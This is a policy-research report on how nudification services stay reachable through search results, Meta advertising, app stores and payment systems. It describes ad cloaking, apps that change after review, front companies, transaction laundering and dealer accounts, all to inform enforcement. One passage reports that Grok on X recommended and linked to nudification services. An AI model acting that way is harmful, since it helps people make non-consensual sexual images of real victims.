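The Institute for Strategic Dialogue also asked six AI chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI, Microsoft Copilot and DeepSeek) for a list of nudification apps, and all six refused. Google, which makes Gemini, and Microsoft therefore each run a chatbot that refused the request and a search engine that returned links for a similar one.

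This suggests that recognising the request is not the main obstacle for Google and Microsoft, which have treated their chatbots and search engines differently. A chatbot writes its own answer, which makes its owner look responsible for the contents, while a search engine directs people to pages that others wrote. One of Google's stated principles is that people should be able to find content unless it is illegal or Google's policies prohibit it (Google, 2026). Victims, parents and journalists also use the same search terms, which is a good reason not to block these searches entirely.

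A search engine can leave nudification tools out of its results and still answer the search. The attorneys general pointed out that searches about building a bomb generally return encyclopedia articles and government pages, and that searches about suicide bring up helplines. For one of Lai's phrases, all three search engines already returned articles about nudification without direct links to the tools. If search companies did the same for other phrases, they would find it harder to exclude general photo editors, which have lawful uses, than sites that openly advertise undressing. Most promotional articles would also remain unless the companies removed those too.

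The chatbots' refusals may be less reliable than the Institute's test suggests. On X, Patane saw Grok recommend and link to nudification services when users asked which app had produced a picture. In one exchange, a user replied to a British government post about banning these services by asking Grok which websites the ban might affect.

Britain made supplying nudification tools a crime in April 2026. Under Google's own principle, that weakens the case for continuing to list them there.

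## Why do advertisements and app stores keep carrying these services?

Advertising platforms charge nudification services for ads, and app stores take a share of what the services' customers spend. These companies check ads and apps before the public sees them, and Meta, Apple and Google all have rules against nudification. Nudification ads and apps still get through, partly because operators deceive the reviewers and partly because the companies have been slow to act on what they already know.

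### How an advertisement reaches a user

To advertise on Facebook or Instagram, an operator opens an advertising account and a Facebook page, uploads a picture or video with a link, sets a budget and picks an audience, such as adult men in one country. Meta's software checks the advertisement against the company's rules before it runs. An approved advertisement enters an automatic auction whenever someone in that audience opens the app, and Meta charges the operator for the views or clicks it wins. Meta can review the advertisement again later, for example after a user reports it.

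Operators get past the first review by cloaking, which means setting their server to show a harmless page to likely reviewers. They can also change the page after it is approved.

When Meta catches an operator, it can close the account, remove the page and block the domain, but all three are easy to replace. The operator of the nudification service CrushAI ran more than 87,000 advertisements across at least 135 Facebook pages, according to The Next Web (2026). Meta alleges that the operator also opened at least 170 business accounts and kept changing domain names, according to Particle.news' *Meta Sues Joy Timeline HK for Running 87,000 ‘Nudify’ App Ads*. If the operator spread the advertisements evenly across the pages, closing one page stopped less than 1 percent of the campaign.

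### Meta's lawsuit and the advertisements that followed

CrushAI depended on advertising far more than the leading sites do. In January 2025 the technology news site 404 Media reported that three CrushAI domains had about 240,000 visitors in total and that 90 percent of the traffic came from Facebook or Instagram. Display advertising supplies less than 3 percent of visits to the leading sites, so an advertising ban that would cut off most of CrushAI's traffic might barely affect them at first.

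In June 2025 Meta sued Joy Timeline HK Limited, the Hong Kong company behind CrushAI, as Indicator reported. Meta also announced new technology for detecting advertisements for nudification services. A week later, all the domains that used the service's name, at least 23, were offline, according to Bellingcat's *Meta’s Suit Against Hong Kong Firm Was Just the Beginning* (2025). A representative told Bellingcat that the project had ended and the team no longer existed. The service may well have closed because it lost its main source of visitors. But Bellingcat found other sites with the same layout and content, so the people behind it could have carried on under another name.

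Other operators kept advertising. Indicator has published four counts that cover most of the period since Meta's announcement. It published the first with the American Sunlight Project, a research group.

| Period | Advertisements found | Approximate monthly rate |
|---|---|---|
| 11 June to early September 2025 | 4,215 | 1,400 |
| 10 September to early December 2025 | 9,156 | 3,300 |
| 4 December 2025 to late January 2026 | 4,431 | 2,800 |
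| February to September 2026 | 11,336 | 1,500 |

The December count brought Indicator's total for 2025 to more than 25,000 advertisements, over half of which ran after Meta announced its detection technology. The monthly rate fell in 2026, which could mean that Meta was catching more of them. It could equally mean that the operators had changed their wording or moved to apps that Indicator wasn't tracking. Indicator is a small newsroom and counted only the advertisements it found, so the real totals are higher by an unknown amount.

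In the September 2026 audit, Indicator found that 5,909 of the 11,336 advertisements, or 52 percent, promoted domains or publishers that it had already documented and shared with Meta. Meta could have found these by comparing new advertisements with the list it already had, without software that can interpret a suggestive picture.

Meta replied that the findings were another case of criminals adapting their tactics to evade moderation, and that it would review the advertisements and act on them. This plausibly explains the 5,427 advertisements from operators Indicator had not documented before, but it explains the rest poorly, because reporters without access to Meta's internal data could see who was behind them.

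### Why removal is different from prevention

Meta eventually removed 85.7 percent of the advertisements in the September audit, but not the other 1,616. That percentage does not show how often users saw the advertisements, which depends partly on when Meta removed them. Suppose an operator buys 100 advertisements and pays for 1,000 views of each. If Meta rejects 86 of them at review, users see the remaining 14 a total of 14,000 times. If Meta approves all 100 and removes 86 after their budgets run out, users see them 100,000 times. Meta removes 86 percent in both cases, but in the second it keeps the payment for all 100,000 views.

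Outsiders usually can't tell how much a particular removal achieved. Indicator says the advertisements in its audit reached millions of users. Removing an advertisement partway through a campaign still prevents some views, and closing an account delays the operator. But Meta sometimes acts late even on the most serious material. Tech Transparency Project's *Meta Ran Hundreds of Paid Ads with Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* (2026) documented more than 300 such advertisements, most of them for AI apps from China, and Meta took days to remove them, according to Ars Technica's *This is the AI men actually use* (2026).

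The audits also understate Meta's enforcement, because they rely on a public library of advertisements that ran on its platforms and so miss everything Meta blocked beforehand. A Meta spokesperson told Reuters that in 18 months the company's systems had blocked or removed 46 million advertisements submitted through its Chinese business partners, usually before users saw them, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The figure covers every kind of violation, and Meta gave no breakdown for nudification, so the share of nudification advertisements it stops in advance is unknown.

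### Advertisements bought through resellers

Many of the advertisers are in China, where the government blocks Facebook and Instagram. Chinese companies that want to reach foreign users on those platforms generally buy advertisements through one of 11 agencies chosen by Meta, known as top-tier resellers. In *Meta's Chinese Partner Behind Deluge of Nudify Ads* (July 2026), the Tech Transparency Project, an advocacy group that investigates large technology companies, traced thousands of advertisements to one of these resellers, GatherOne. It could do this because EU law requires platforms to disclose who placed and paid for each advertisement.

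The group found 210 Facebook pages that named GatherOne in their disclosures and had together run 30,800 advertisements for face-swap and other AI apps in the EU. About a quarter of the advertisements, just over 7,600 from 43 pages, promoted apps that the group had confirmed could undress women or put them into sexual images. The group could not test many of the other apps because they had left the stores or kept their main features behind a paywall, so the 30,800 total includes an unknown number of advertisements for harmless apps.

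Meta had removed advertisements from 179 of the 210 pages for breaking its rules on sexual content. At least two dozen of the pages kept advertising afterwards. One had an advertisement removed under Meta's policy on child sexual exploitation and then ran 340 more.

Resellers weaken Meta's review of advertisements because Meta gives their accounts special treatment. Meta does not immediately act when its automated systems flag a reseller's advertisements, according to internal documents that Reuters obtained and the Tech Transparency Project cites. Resellers can also share their accounts with smaller agencies, which puts another company between Meta and the advertiser. Late in 2024, Meta readmitted 4,000 of these agencies after a suspension. They brought Meta $240 million a year, about half of it from advertisements that broke its safety rules, according to Fortune (2025).

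These documents are the best evidence that money affects enforcement. Meta's revenue from China was $18.35 billion in 2024, about a tenth of its total, and the company calculated that 19 percent of that revenue came from scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. Nudification probably accounts for a tiny part of that share. Meta has little reason to protect these advertisers in particular, but stricter checks on resellers would also cost it revenue from many other advertisers.

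Meta told Bloomberg that it takes "aggressive steps" against nudification apps and that advertisers who break its rules risk fines and losing their accounts. It also banned one app that GatherOne's clients had promoted and stopped accepting links to several others, according to the Daily Herald. GatherOne said it had suspended applications for new advertising accounts from nudification, face-swap and AI-girlfriend services. Since nearly all Chinese advertising on Meta passes through 11 agencies, those agencies could block these ads more effectively than bans on individual accounts can, but only if all 11 refuse them. If only GatherOne does, its clients can apply to the other ten.

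Only about 40 of the 11,336 advertisements in Indicator's September audit appeared to come from GatherOne, although the Tech Transparency Project had just found thousands from the company. The two groups were evidently looking at different parts of a much larger supply, which suggests that each investigation misses a lot.

The disclosures that exposed GatherOne are also easy to falsify. Indicator found in 2025 that advertisers could enter fake or nonsensical names in the EU disclosures, while those for Singapore and Taiwan were more accurate. If Meta verified names in the EU as well, banned advertisers would find it harder to return under new names.

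### Advertising outside Meta

Adult advertising networks, which sell space on pornography sites, would suit a nudification service because the audience is already looking for sexual images and the operator has less need to disguise what it sells. There appears to be no public count of these advertisements comparable to those for Meta, so nobody outside the industry knows how many the networks carry or reject.

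The traffic estimates suggest that Meta gets more attention than its share of visits justifies. Display advertising brought the ten leading sites about five times as many visits as Facebook and Instagram did, though the estimates don't show how many of those visits came from pornography sites. Apps probably depend on Meta more than the websites do.

TikTok also bans advertisements for nudification apps but ran some anyway, according to Daily AI News' *TikTok ran ads for AI apps that let users undress strangers*.

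Advertising boycotts of pirate sites try to deprive those sites of income by stopping companies from buying space on them. Nudification services buy advertising space themselves, so if a campaign persuaded any of these networks to refuse their ads, the services would lose customers rather than advertising income.

### What the app-store audits counted

Apple and Google review each app before they list it, and they keep up to 30 percent of what users spend on subscriptions and other in-app purchases. In January 2026, Tech Transparency Project's *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores* identified 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could undress women in photos or show them in very little clothing. These were 64 different apps, 38 of which were in both stores. The researchers tested only the apps' free features, using AI-generated pictures of women who do not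 exist.

The apps had 705 million downloads and $117 million in revenue over their lifetimes, according to the analytics company AppMagic. At the maximum rate, the two stores' share would be about $35 million. In October the group published a second large audit, in which it searched from accounts set up as a 13-year-old boy's. It found 135 apps with 5.5 billion downloads and $3.9 billion in revenue.

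The apparent rises over nine months, almost eightfold in downloads and 33-fold in revenue, come from a wider search rather than real growth. The October audit used more search terms, including ordinary phrases for photo editors and video generators, which brought in some of the most popular apps in the stores. Both audits also count all of each app's downloads and revenue since its launch, whatever people used it for, so the total of 5.5 billion downloads, about two for every three people alive, includes uses other than nudification.

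One app in the January audit makes talking avatars, dance videos and lip-sync animations, and has more than 10 million downloads. It produced a topless video when the researchers typed a request for one, but most of its customers may never have tried this. The totals therefore measure how many people have installed an app that can undress a person in a photo. They are weak evidence of how many have used it that way, and the $3.9 billion should not be compared with Indicator's revenue estimate for websites built for the purpose.

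The apps' other uses also affect the stores' incentives. Thirty percent of $3.9 billion is almost $1.2 billion, but presumably most of that comes from ordinary photo editing. Apple and Google would lose very little by giving up the income from nudification. Removing a popular editor because it lacks a filter to block nudification would cost them more and annoy its ordinary users, which may be one reason such apps survive.

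Age limits did little to keep the apps from children. In the October test, teenage accounts with parental controls on could still download 24 of the apps from Apple and 51 from Google, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nudify Apps on Apple and Google Teen Accounts* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's coverage. Both stores base age ratings largely on developers' descriptions of their own apps. The Tech Transparency Project found that both stores also showed the teenage accounts advertisements for nudification apps.

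### Face-swap apps without a filter

A face-swap app puts the face from one picture onto the body in another. It becomes a nudification tool if the user supplies a nude body and the app doesn't block it. In *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe*, Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026), of Cornell and Georgetown, checked how often apps block such pictures. They collected 420 apps from the two stores and excluded those that had disappeared, did not work or did not let users supply both pictures, which left 155.

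For each of the 155 apps, the researchers tried to swap four clothed people's faces onto nude bodies. The four pairs covered men and women with lighter and darker skin, and all the pictures were AI-generated. An app failed the test if it completed all four swaps, and 109 apps failed. Thirty refused all four. The other 16 refused some, and eight of those allowed only pictures of people with darker skin, so their nudity filters apparently worked less well on those pictures.

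None of the 109 apps mentioned nudification in its store description, so a reviewer looking for suspicious marketing would find nothing wrong with them. Reading the apps' warnings would not reliably identify the problem either, because some apps told users not to upload explicit pictures and then processed them anyway. Popular apps were no more likely to have a working filter than obscure ones.

On Apple's store, 80 percent of the apps tested failed, compared with 59 percent on Google's. Daffalla and colleagues suggest that store rules may explain the gap. Google requires apps that offer generative AI to block restricted content, while Apple had no specific safety rule for them at the time. The two stores also attract different developers, so the comparison is only suggestive. Even if Google's rule helps, most of the tested apps it covers did not comply with it.

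The test checks for missing safeguards, and the result is more hopeful than it first appears because many developers whose apps failed probably never intended them for abuse. The 30 apps that refused every picture show that filters are practical, and developers who want to stay in the stores have a reason to add them. Apple and Google could run the same four swaps before approving an app. Zeng told Indicator that neither the developers nor the stores were taking the necessary precautions. In June 2026, Indicator reported that Apple and Google had removed 43 apps it had flagged.

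### Apps that change after approval

Testing before approval would not catch an app that hides its harmful features from the reviewer. In November 2026, WIRED and AI Forensics, a non-profit that investigates technology platforms, exposed a network of more than 400 apps and domains. Many supposedly offered something mundane, such as language lessons or workout coaching. One sold virtual coins for turning pet photos into portraits.

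When someone installed one of these apps, it sent the operator's server information about the user, including where they had come from. The server then showed them either the harmless version or a hidden website that put people from uploaded photos into sexual scenes. One apparent trigger for the hidden website was installing the app after clicking an associated advertisement on Facebook or Instagram, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nudify Apps Network* (2026), which summarises WIRED's investigation.

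This is cloaking across two companies. A store reviewer who opened the app directly would see pet portraits. A Meta reviewer who followed the advertisement would reach an ordinary page in an official app store, which looks more trustworthy than an unknown website. To find the hidden version, a reviewer would have to click the advertisement, install the app and open it, and those steps span both companies' platforms.

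The Taiwanese news report *日常AI工具暗藏性深偽功能 研究揭廣告與商店審核漏洞* (林承志, 2026) states that AI Forensics traced 444 apps to the network, but that on 11 September only 27 were still in Google's store and 21 in Apple's. The network had been publishing apps for about a year, at times dozens a week. Its operators evidently expected to lose most of them and kept replacing them. The researchers also identified more than 84,000 Meta advertisements since January that fitted the network's pattern, over seven times as many as Indicator found for websites between February and September. *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the researchers traced the apps to Chinese developers and a Hong Kong company.

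Meta told WIRED that it had acted against 11,600 advertising accounts linked to the network's domains and had blocked 209 apps from advertising. If those accounts placed the 84,000 advertisements, each ran an average of about seven, so closing one account stops very few advertisements. Meta also said it had banned the operator in 2025, but such a ban is hard to enforce when a company can advertise through thousands of accounts that do not carry its name.

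Google had already removed most of the apps in its store before WIRED asked about them. Apple removed 19 after WIRED gave it the related domains. Apple said that the apps had followed its rules during review and that the developers had changed the web content afterwards. But Apple could find the apps once it had the domains, which suggests that Meta could help with little effort. Meta knows which domains and apps a banned advertiser has promoted, and could pass them to Apple and Google as soon as it bans the advertiser.

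Apple revised its rules on 16 October, three days after the Tech Transparency Project asked it to comment on that month's audit. The new text explicitly covers apps that generate non-consensual intimate imagery, and apps that hide their purpose during review and reveal harmful features after approval. Google's rules already prohibited apps that claim to undress people, even as a joke.

In *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts*, software developer Tsai (2026) doubts that Apple's new wording will matter. Tsai notes that Apple's announcement describes this behaviour as already prohibited, and argues that a review before release can never stop a developer from changing the app later. That seems right about review, although clearer rules may make it easier to punish developers afterwards. Tougher punishment has drawbacks too, since developers can't fix a violation if they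 aren't told what it was. Phillip Shoemaker, who used to run Apple's app review, describes a developer of an AI photo app who lost their account and received a notice that cited no app, date or screenshot.

### Whether access fell in 2026

The app stores came under repeated pressure during 2026, and tests by several groups roughly show how they responded. After the January audit, Apple said it had removed 28 apps, and Google removed 31, but searches still turned up nudify apps. In April, Tech Transparency Project's *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps* reported that 18 of the 46 apps returned by Apple's searches and 20 of the 49 returned by Google's could undress women or show them scantily clad. Both stores also ran ads for such apps in search results and suggested searches that led to more of them. Apple then removed another 15 apps and Google another seven.

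Search results in the app stores later changed. When the Institute for Strategic Dialogue searched the stores, it found nudification apps in March but not in June. By the October audit, both stores blocked four of the most explicit search terms and Apple blocked a fifth, so explicit searches often returned nothing.

Blocking those terms did not remove the apps. The October researchers found their 135 apps mostly by searching for ordinary editing tools, and the disguised network didn't need store searches because it brought in users through Meta's advertisements. Because the October search was wider, its count can't show that the number of apps grew, but it does show that the stores had not cleared them out by June.

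A person who wants to make a fake nude image of a classmate now has to try several ordinary-looking apps or see the right advertisement, which may put off some people who are merely curious. The effect is unknown because none of these audits compared monthly downloads of the same apps before and after the blocks. AppMagic's download estimates should make that comparison possible.

Pressuring developers may have achieved more than removing their apps. When the Tech Transparency Project retested three apps from the January audit, all of them refused to produce nudity, though they would still put a woman in a bikini. Removal stops new downloads, but the October researchers found that apps already on the test phones kept working after the stores removed them. A filter on the developer's server also applies to existing users. Pressure works only on developers who would rather lose the feature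 than the store listing, which rules out the people behind the disguised apps.

Chad Steel, a digital forensics researcher at George Mason University, doubts that action by stores and social networks will limit access much. Steel told Bloomberg, in an article republished by Claims Journal as *Instagram, Facebook Ran AI ‘Nudify’ Ads from China, NGO Says* (2026), that many teenagers already know how to reach the services through messaging apps or their websites. In Steel's survey of 557 American teenagers, more than half said they had used a nudification tool on a picture of themselves or someone else. Thorn found that 2 percent had made deepfake nudes of others. Steel's inclusion of pictures of themselves seems unlikely to explain so large a gap, but the two surveys may have recruited very different teenagers. If Steel's figure is closer to the truth, blocking advertisements and apps comes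 too late for many of the teenagers most likely to use the tools. If Thorn's is closer, most teenagers have never used such a tool, and an advertisement could still introduce them to one.

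## How do the services take payment, and what happens when processors cut them off?

Most mainstream payment companies ban nudification services, but many of the services still take money from ordinary bank cards. They either hide what they sell or use another company that turns the card payment into something else before it reaches them.

### How a card payment works

Suppose a customer buys $15 of credits with a Visa card. The issuing bank gave him the card. The service's operator is the merchant, and its acquirer accepts card payments for it. Visa runs the network that connects the issuing bank and the acquirer.

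When the customer enters a card number, the acquirer sends a request through Visa to the issuing bank, which approves or declines it within seconds. The issuing bank later sends the money through Visa to the acquirer, which deducts its fees and pays the operator. If the customer disputes the charge, the issuing bank can take the money back from the acquirer, which bears the loss if the operator has disappeared. Acquirers therefore have a financial reason to check their merchants, and they often hold back part of a risky merchant's revenue.

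None of these companies sees the photo or the finished image. The issuing bank sees the amount, the merchant's name and location, and a code for the type of business. These codes are broad. Gun sellers, for example, had no code of their own until the International Organization for Standardization created one in 2022. The network sees the same details for every bank's customers, so it can notice odd patterns across thousands of purchases.

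The acquirer usually knows the most about the merchant, because the merchant had to give it a business description, a website and a bank account. A processor with a quick online application often fills this role. Ferguson and Meador of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) stated that the vast majority of US merchants take cards through processors such as Stripe and Square.

An issuing bank can block a merchant only for its own cardholders. The acquirer can close the merchant's account, which stops payments from every card. Visa can order even an acquirer that wants to keep the business to drop a merchant, and can fine it for failing to. But all three have to know which merchants are really nudification services.

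### What researchers found on the payment pages

Gibson and colleagues visited their 20 sites from the United States and bought nothing. Besides cryptocurrency, PayPal and cards, three sites offered Apple Wallet and two took payment through Patreon, a subscription platform for artists and writers. Venmo, Cash App and Alipay each appeared on one site. Another site accepted "skins", decorative items from video games that players trade for money.

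The Institute for Strategic Dialogue automatically scanned its 181 sites for the names, logos and code of payment companies. It found Square on 39 sites, Stripe on 27, PayPal on 20, Visa on 19 and Mastercard on 14. It did not check whether the sites could take payments, and it cautions that a company's name or logo does not confirm a working merchant account.

A payment company's logo is weak evidence that it handles a site's payments, because an operator can copy the logo to reassure customers or leave it up after losing the account. Of the 27 sites counted for Stripe, two contained its code, which is better evidence that the company was involved, and the other 25 only mentioned it. The figure for Square is even odder, because a shop that takes cards through Square would normally show the Visa logo too. The scan may have picked up the word "square" where picture-editing sites used it to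 describe an image's shape.

The scan also missed payment methods. It found references to cryptocurrency on only 24 of the 181 sites, or 13 percent, while Gibson and colleagues found it on 17 of 20. The Institute thinks its number is too low because several payment firms create a new cryptocurrency address for each purchase, which an automated scan cannot see. A site that takes cards through another business may also not show the processor's name until the last step. The scan is therefore better evidence of which brands operators advertise than of which companies handle the money.

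The Institute learned more by manually following the payment pages of 28 busy sites. It found card checkouts that ended in cryptocurrency, currency bought inside Telegram, and private individuals who collected money for the operator. It didn't complete any purchases either, since that would have meant paying the people it was investigating.

### Payments disguised as other purchases

Bellingcat's *Behind a Secretive Global Network of Non-Consensual Deepfake Pornography* (February 2024) gives the most detailed account of disguised payments. It links four services (Clothoff, DrawNudes, Nudify and Undress) through their shared designs, servers and company names. Together, the four services used, or tried to use, more than a dozen payment companies. The payment options varied by the customer's country, and many appeared and disappeared within weeks.

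Some nudification sellers have used transaction laundering, which means hiding what they sell from payment processors by taking the money through another site. One Nudify site sent customers who chose to pay by card to a second site with a blander name, which took the money through Stripe. A Clothoff salesperson sent customers to what looked like a computer repair business, which took payment through PayPal. PayPal could have checked the repair site carefully and found nothing about nudification on it.

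Clothoff also sold credits through G2A, a large marketplace for video games. A salesperson told the customer to buy a particular game key from a particular seller, then added credits to the customer's Clothoff account. This looked like a game purchase to G2A and the customer's bank. Because digital goods aren't shipped, nobody noticed that the buyer had received something else.

Front companies can make a payment account easier to obtain as well as harder to trace. One of the busiest sites that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue examined had companies registered in England and Belize, and terms of service under Estonian law. One company collected the customers' money and another provided the service. An acquirer that checked only the company collecting the money would see an ordinary British company.

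Some accounts were barely disguised. Bellingcat reported that Clothoff and DrawNudes shared an account at the cryptocurrency company Coinbase under the name "ClothOffAI". Coinbase bans adult services, and its staff could have worked out what the account sold by looking up the name.

### Card payments that end in cryptocurrency

A customer can pay in cryptocurrency without already owning any, because some companies sell it by card and send it straight to another person's digital wallet. The customer enters his card details in a familiar form and gets his credits. His bank sees a purchase from a cryptocurrency seller, and the operator receives cryptocurrency.

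In 2025, Lakatos found that some of the 85 sites in his review used Coinbase, PayPal, Mercuryo and Telegram to accept card payments, either directly or through an intermediary called Luxury Fintech. Mercuryo helps people buy cryptocurrency. When a nudification site uses an intermediary, Mercuryo may know only the intermediary.

In these sales, Visa and the acquirer deal with a cryptocurrency seller, and refusing to serve it would also cut off its many lawful customers. The seller is better placed to act because it knows which wallet receives the money. It could refuse to send anything to a wallet it learned belonged to a nudification service. But the operator could open a new wallet in minutes, so the seller would have to keep checking where its customers came from.

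Cryptocurrency reduces an operator's dependence on payment companies without ending it. *How Cryptocurrency Turns to Cash in Russian Banks* (Krebs, 2024) describes how the investigator Richard Sanders signed up for 122 cybercrime services and traced where the payments went. One firm registered in Canada processed payments for dozens of Russian cryptocurrency exchanges and cybercrime sites. The research did not concern nudification, but it suggests that the firms behind cryptocurrency payments can be as concentrated as the banks they replace.

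### Telegram Stars and app-store payments

Nudification bots on Telegram can take payment in Stars, a currency that people buy in the Telegram app, often through Apple's or Google's store, and spend inside Telegram. The customer gives the bot Stars and receives the image. Apple or Google can see that the customer bought Stars, but not how they were spent. Telegram runs both the currency and the platform the bots use, so it can see where the Stars go and stop the payment.

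Many nudification bots on Telegram accept only Stars or other in-app payments, according to the Institute for Strategic Dialogue. Customers don't have to give a bot their card details, which probably makes them feel safer. At least four of the 28 websites the institute studied by hand also took Stars, so a website that loses its card account can send customers to Telegram to pay.

Apple and Google ban nudification apps from their stores, yet they process payments that end up with nudification bots. They can't fix this by inspecting individual purchases of Stars, but they could require Telegram to keep these bots off its payment system as a condition of staying in their stores. Telegram needs the stores to reach most phone users, so this requirement would be much harder to ignore than another complaint about a single bot.

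The stores' own payment systems have also handled payments more directly, without a separate currency. The disguised apps that WIRED exposed in 2026 let customers pay with Apple Pay and Google Pay, according to a passage Tsai quotes.

### Payments to private individuals

Some services pay people they call dealers to collect money through personal accounts. A customer sends money to a dealer through an app such as Venmo, Cash App, Zelle or Revolut, and the dealer presumably keeps a share and forwards the rest. On the app, this looks like one person paying another.

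The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that one site with more than a million visitors a month recruited dealers through a public Google form and advertised earnings of $1,000 to $5,000 a month. If a dealer keeps 10 percent, which is only a guess, they must take $10,000 in payments to earn $1,000. At $15 a purchase, that is about 670 payments a month, or 22 a day. Few private individuals receive that many small payments from strangers, so a payment app could look for this pattern without having to identify what was sold. A dealer could hide the pattern by spreading payments across several accounts, but would need enough friends or false identities to open them.

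### What each method costs the operator

| Method | What the customer's bank sees | Who is best placed to stop it | Main cost to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card account in the service's own name | A payment to the service | Acquirer or card network | Ordinary fees, and a high risk of closure |
| Card account of a front business | A payment to an unrelated business | Acquirer or card network, if it discovers the link | Setting up fronts, and losing money held in closed accounts |
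| Card payment that ends in cryptocurrency | A purchase of cryptocurrency | The company selling it | Extra fees and abandoned purchases |
| Customer's own cryptocurrency | Nothing, or an earlier purchase from an exchange | The firm that handles the payment, if there is one | Discounts, and customers who do not own any |
| Telegram Stars | A purchase from an app store or Telegram | Telegram | The store's share of the price |
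| Dealer | A payment to a private person | The payment app | The dealer's share, delays and theft |

Ordinary card fees are a small share of the price unless the purchase is tiny. Stripe's standard fee was 2.9 percent plus 30 cents, according to 404 Media. On a $15 purchase, that is about 74 cents, or 5 percent. On a single image at the 2024 average price of 31 cents, the fee would be 30.9 cents, leaving the operator a tenth of a cent, which is one good reason to sell credits in bundles.

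App stores keep up to 30 percent of a purchase. On a $15 purchase that would be $4.50, six times the card fee, but on a $1 image it would be 30 cents, slightly less than the card fee of 33 cents. Stars therefore suit bots that sell one image at a time, but would be an expensive replacement for card payments on a website that sells monthly subscriptions.

The discounts of 10 to 20 percent for paying in cryptocurrency cost the operator $1.50 to $3 on a $15 purchase. That is at least twice the ordinary card fee, so the fee alone can't explain them. Operators may offer the discounts because front businesses and frozen balances make cards expensive, in which case they have already prepared for losing card payments. But if they need the discounts to persuade reluctant customers to use cryptocurrency, losing card payments would hurt their business.

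Abandoned purchases could cost the services more than any fee. Mercuryo (2026) says that simplifying its purchase process increased the share of people who completed a cryptocurrency purchase by 75 percent. If so, the older process lost about 43 of every 100 sales that the simpler one would have made. This claim is a company's advertising, and it compares two ways of buying cryptocurrency, not cryptocurrency with cards. But those customers had presumably set out to buy cryptocurrency, and someone who only wants a picture may give up sooner.

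Of these losses, the loss of buyers' trust is the hardest to measure. A man buying a fake nude of a colleague may not want to send money to a stranger who knows what it is for, and he can't easily get a refund if no credits arrive. A legitimate-looking card form solves this problem, which is probably why services keep rebuilding their card payments after losing them instead of telling everyone to use cryptocurrency.

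### Closing accounts after journalists ask

Payment companies acted quickly when Bellingcat asked about specific accounts. A Nudify site's Stripe account stopped working, and the PayPal account that a Clothoff dealer had offered disappeared. Shopify disabled the fake repair site, Patreon removed an account that sold credits for Undress, and G2A suspended the sellers and said it had reported them to the authorities. After Bellingcat published its investigation, Skinsback, which had handled Clothoff's trades in game items, also closed Clothoff's account.

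These closures show that the companies were willing to enforce their rules once someone else had investigated, but they are poor evidence that closures reduce use. Each closure removed one payment route from a network that was already rotating through more than a dozen. Bellingcat watched one seller's account on another gaming marketplace make about 200 sales of image credits in a week. At that rate the account would make under 900 sales a month, while a successful site may make thousands, so closing it would be an inconvenience.

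Clothoff's visitor numbers were still rising in late 2025, so the closures clearly did not put it out of business. They may have slowed its growth or reduced its sales, which visitor numbers don't measure.

Payment companies could find many of these accounts without waiting for journalists to report them. An investigator can make a small purchase from a nudification service and see which merchant name appears on the card statement. The card network can then identify the acquirer, even if the merchant is a front that looks legitimate. Levchenko and colleagues used test purchases to find the banks that processed payments for goods advertised in spam. Academics have good ethical reasons not to pay nudification operators, but a card network could arrange the purchases and then cancel the payments.

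Repeating these purchases would also show how many acquirers the services share, which matters more than any single closure. If three acquirers handle most of the card payments, Visa and Mastercard could do the services great damage by pressing those three. If the payments are spread over hundreds of small accounts at large processors, stopping them would require each processor to improve its own checks. Nobody appears to have published this information for nudification services.

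### The attorneys general's letter

On 22 August 2025, state attorneys general wrote to Visa, Mastercard, American Express, PayPal, Google and Apple. They asked the companies to describe what, if anything, they do to identify nudification tools and synthetic NCII and stop payments for them, and to commit to doing more. The signatories came from 44 states and three territories, according to Payments Dive.

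The attorneys general wanted companies to search for these sellers and remove them, not just respond to reports. They pointed out that payment companies had withdrawn from other harmful businesses, citing Mastercard's break with Pornhub. They also welcomed recent action by some payment companies, referring to Bellingcat's investigation and the Civitai case.

The letter set no deadline and made no threats. NAAG's announcement, *State and Territory Attorneys General Urge Tech and Payment Platforms* (2025), also described the attorneys general only as urging the companies to act. But one signatory, the South Carolina Attorney General, publicly warned of "potential legal consequences" in *Attorney General Alan Wilson demands payment platforms stop enabling predators* (2025).

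Mastercard told Payments Dive that it had "zero tolerance for unlawful activity" and investigated specific cases when it saw or learned of them, but did not say how actively it looks for them. The other five companies did not immediately comment, and none of the six appears to have published a full answer to the two requests. In May 2026 the campaign group UltraViolet (2026) complained to attorneys general that payment processors had not heeded them. Consistent with that complaint, the disguised apps were still taking Apple Pay and Google Pay more than a year after the letter. However, UltraViolet is an advocacy group, and a company could have improved its checks without announcing it.

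### What the card networks' rules require

In response to a shareholder proposal, Visa said it needed no new policy because it already bans illegal activity, according to Payment Expert (2026). Critics replied that this leaves new harms unaddressed until the law prohibits them. Their objection was stronger when few places had banned the tools themselves. Britain made supplying them a crime in April 2026, so Visa's ban should now cover any sale there, even if the operator is abroad.

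Since 2021, Mastercard has had a more specific rule for adult sites, which requires acquirers to make sure the sites document the age and consent of the people shown. A nudification service that never contacts the woman in the photo cannot meet that standard. Services that still reach the card networks do so mostly by hiding what they are, so a stricter rule would change little without better detection.

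Legal risk may give the companies a stronger reason to look. In July 2026, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, demanded that Apple remove eight nudification apps and Google five, according to TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting* (2026). Chiu also wrote in his letters that both companies had known for almost a year about their role in processing payments for unlawful purchases, according to InternetUA's *Apple та Google мають видаляти додатки для оголення зображень людей* (2026), which adds that California lets victims sue third parties that help create nudified images.

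The San Francisco letters suggest the attorneys general's polite request may have mattered more than its wording implied. California's law covers companies that knowingly or recklessly help. A payment company can say it didn't know what a computer repair site was selling, but that defence weakens with each warning it gets from an official or journalist.

Processors also face some federal pressure not to refuse customers. In March 2026 the FTC warned Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and Stripe about denying services to customers because of their political or religious views (Roland, 2026, *Visa, Mastercard, PayPal, Stripe warned about 'debanking' by US FTC*). The FTC said that refusals inconsistent with a company's own terms could lead to an investigation. The warning should not protect nudification services, which break those terms, but it may make processors nervous about closing accounts on suspicion,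 particularly those of general photo editors and lawful adult businesses.

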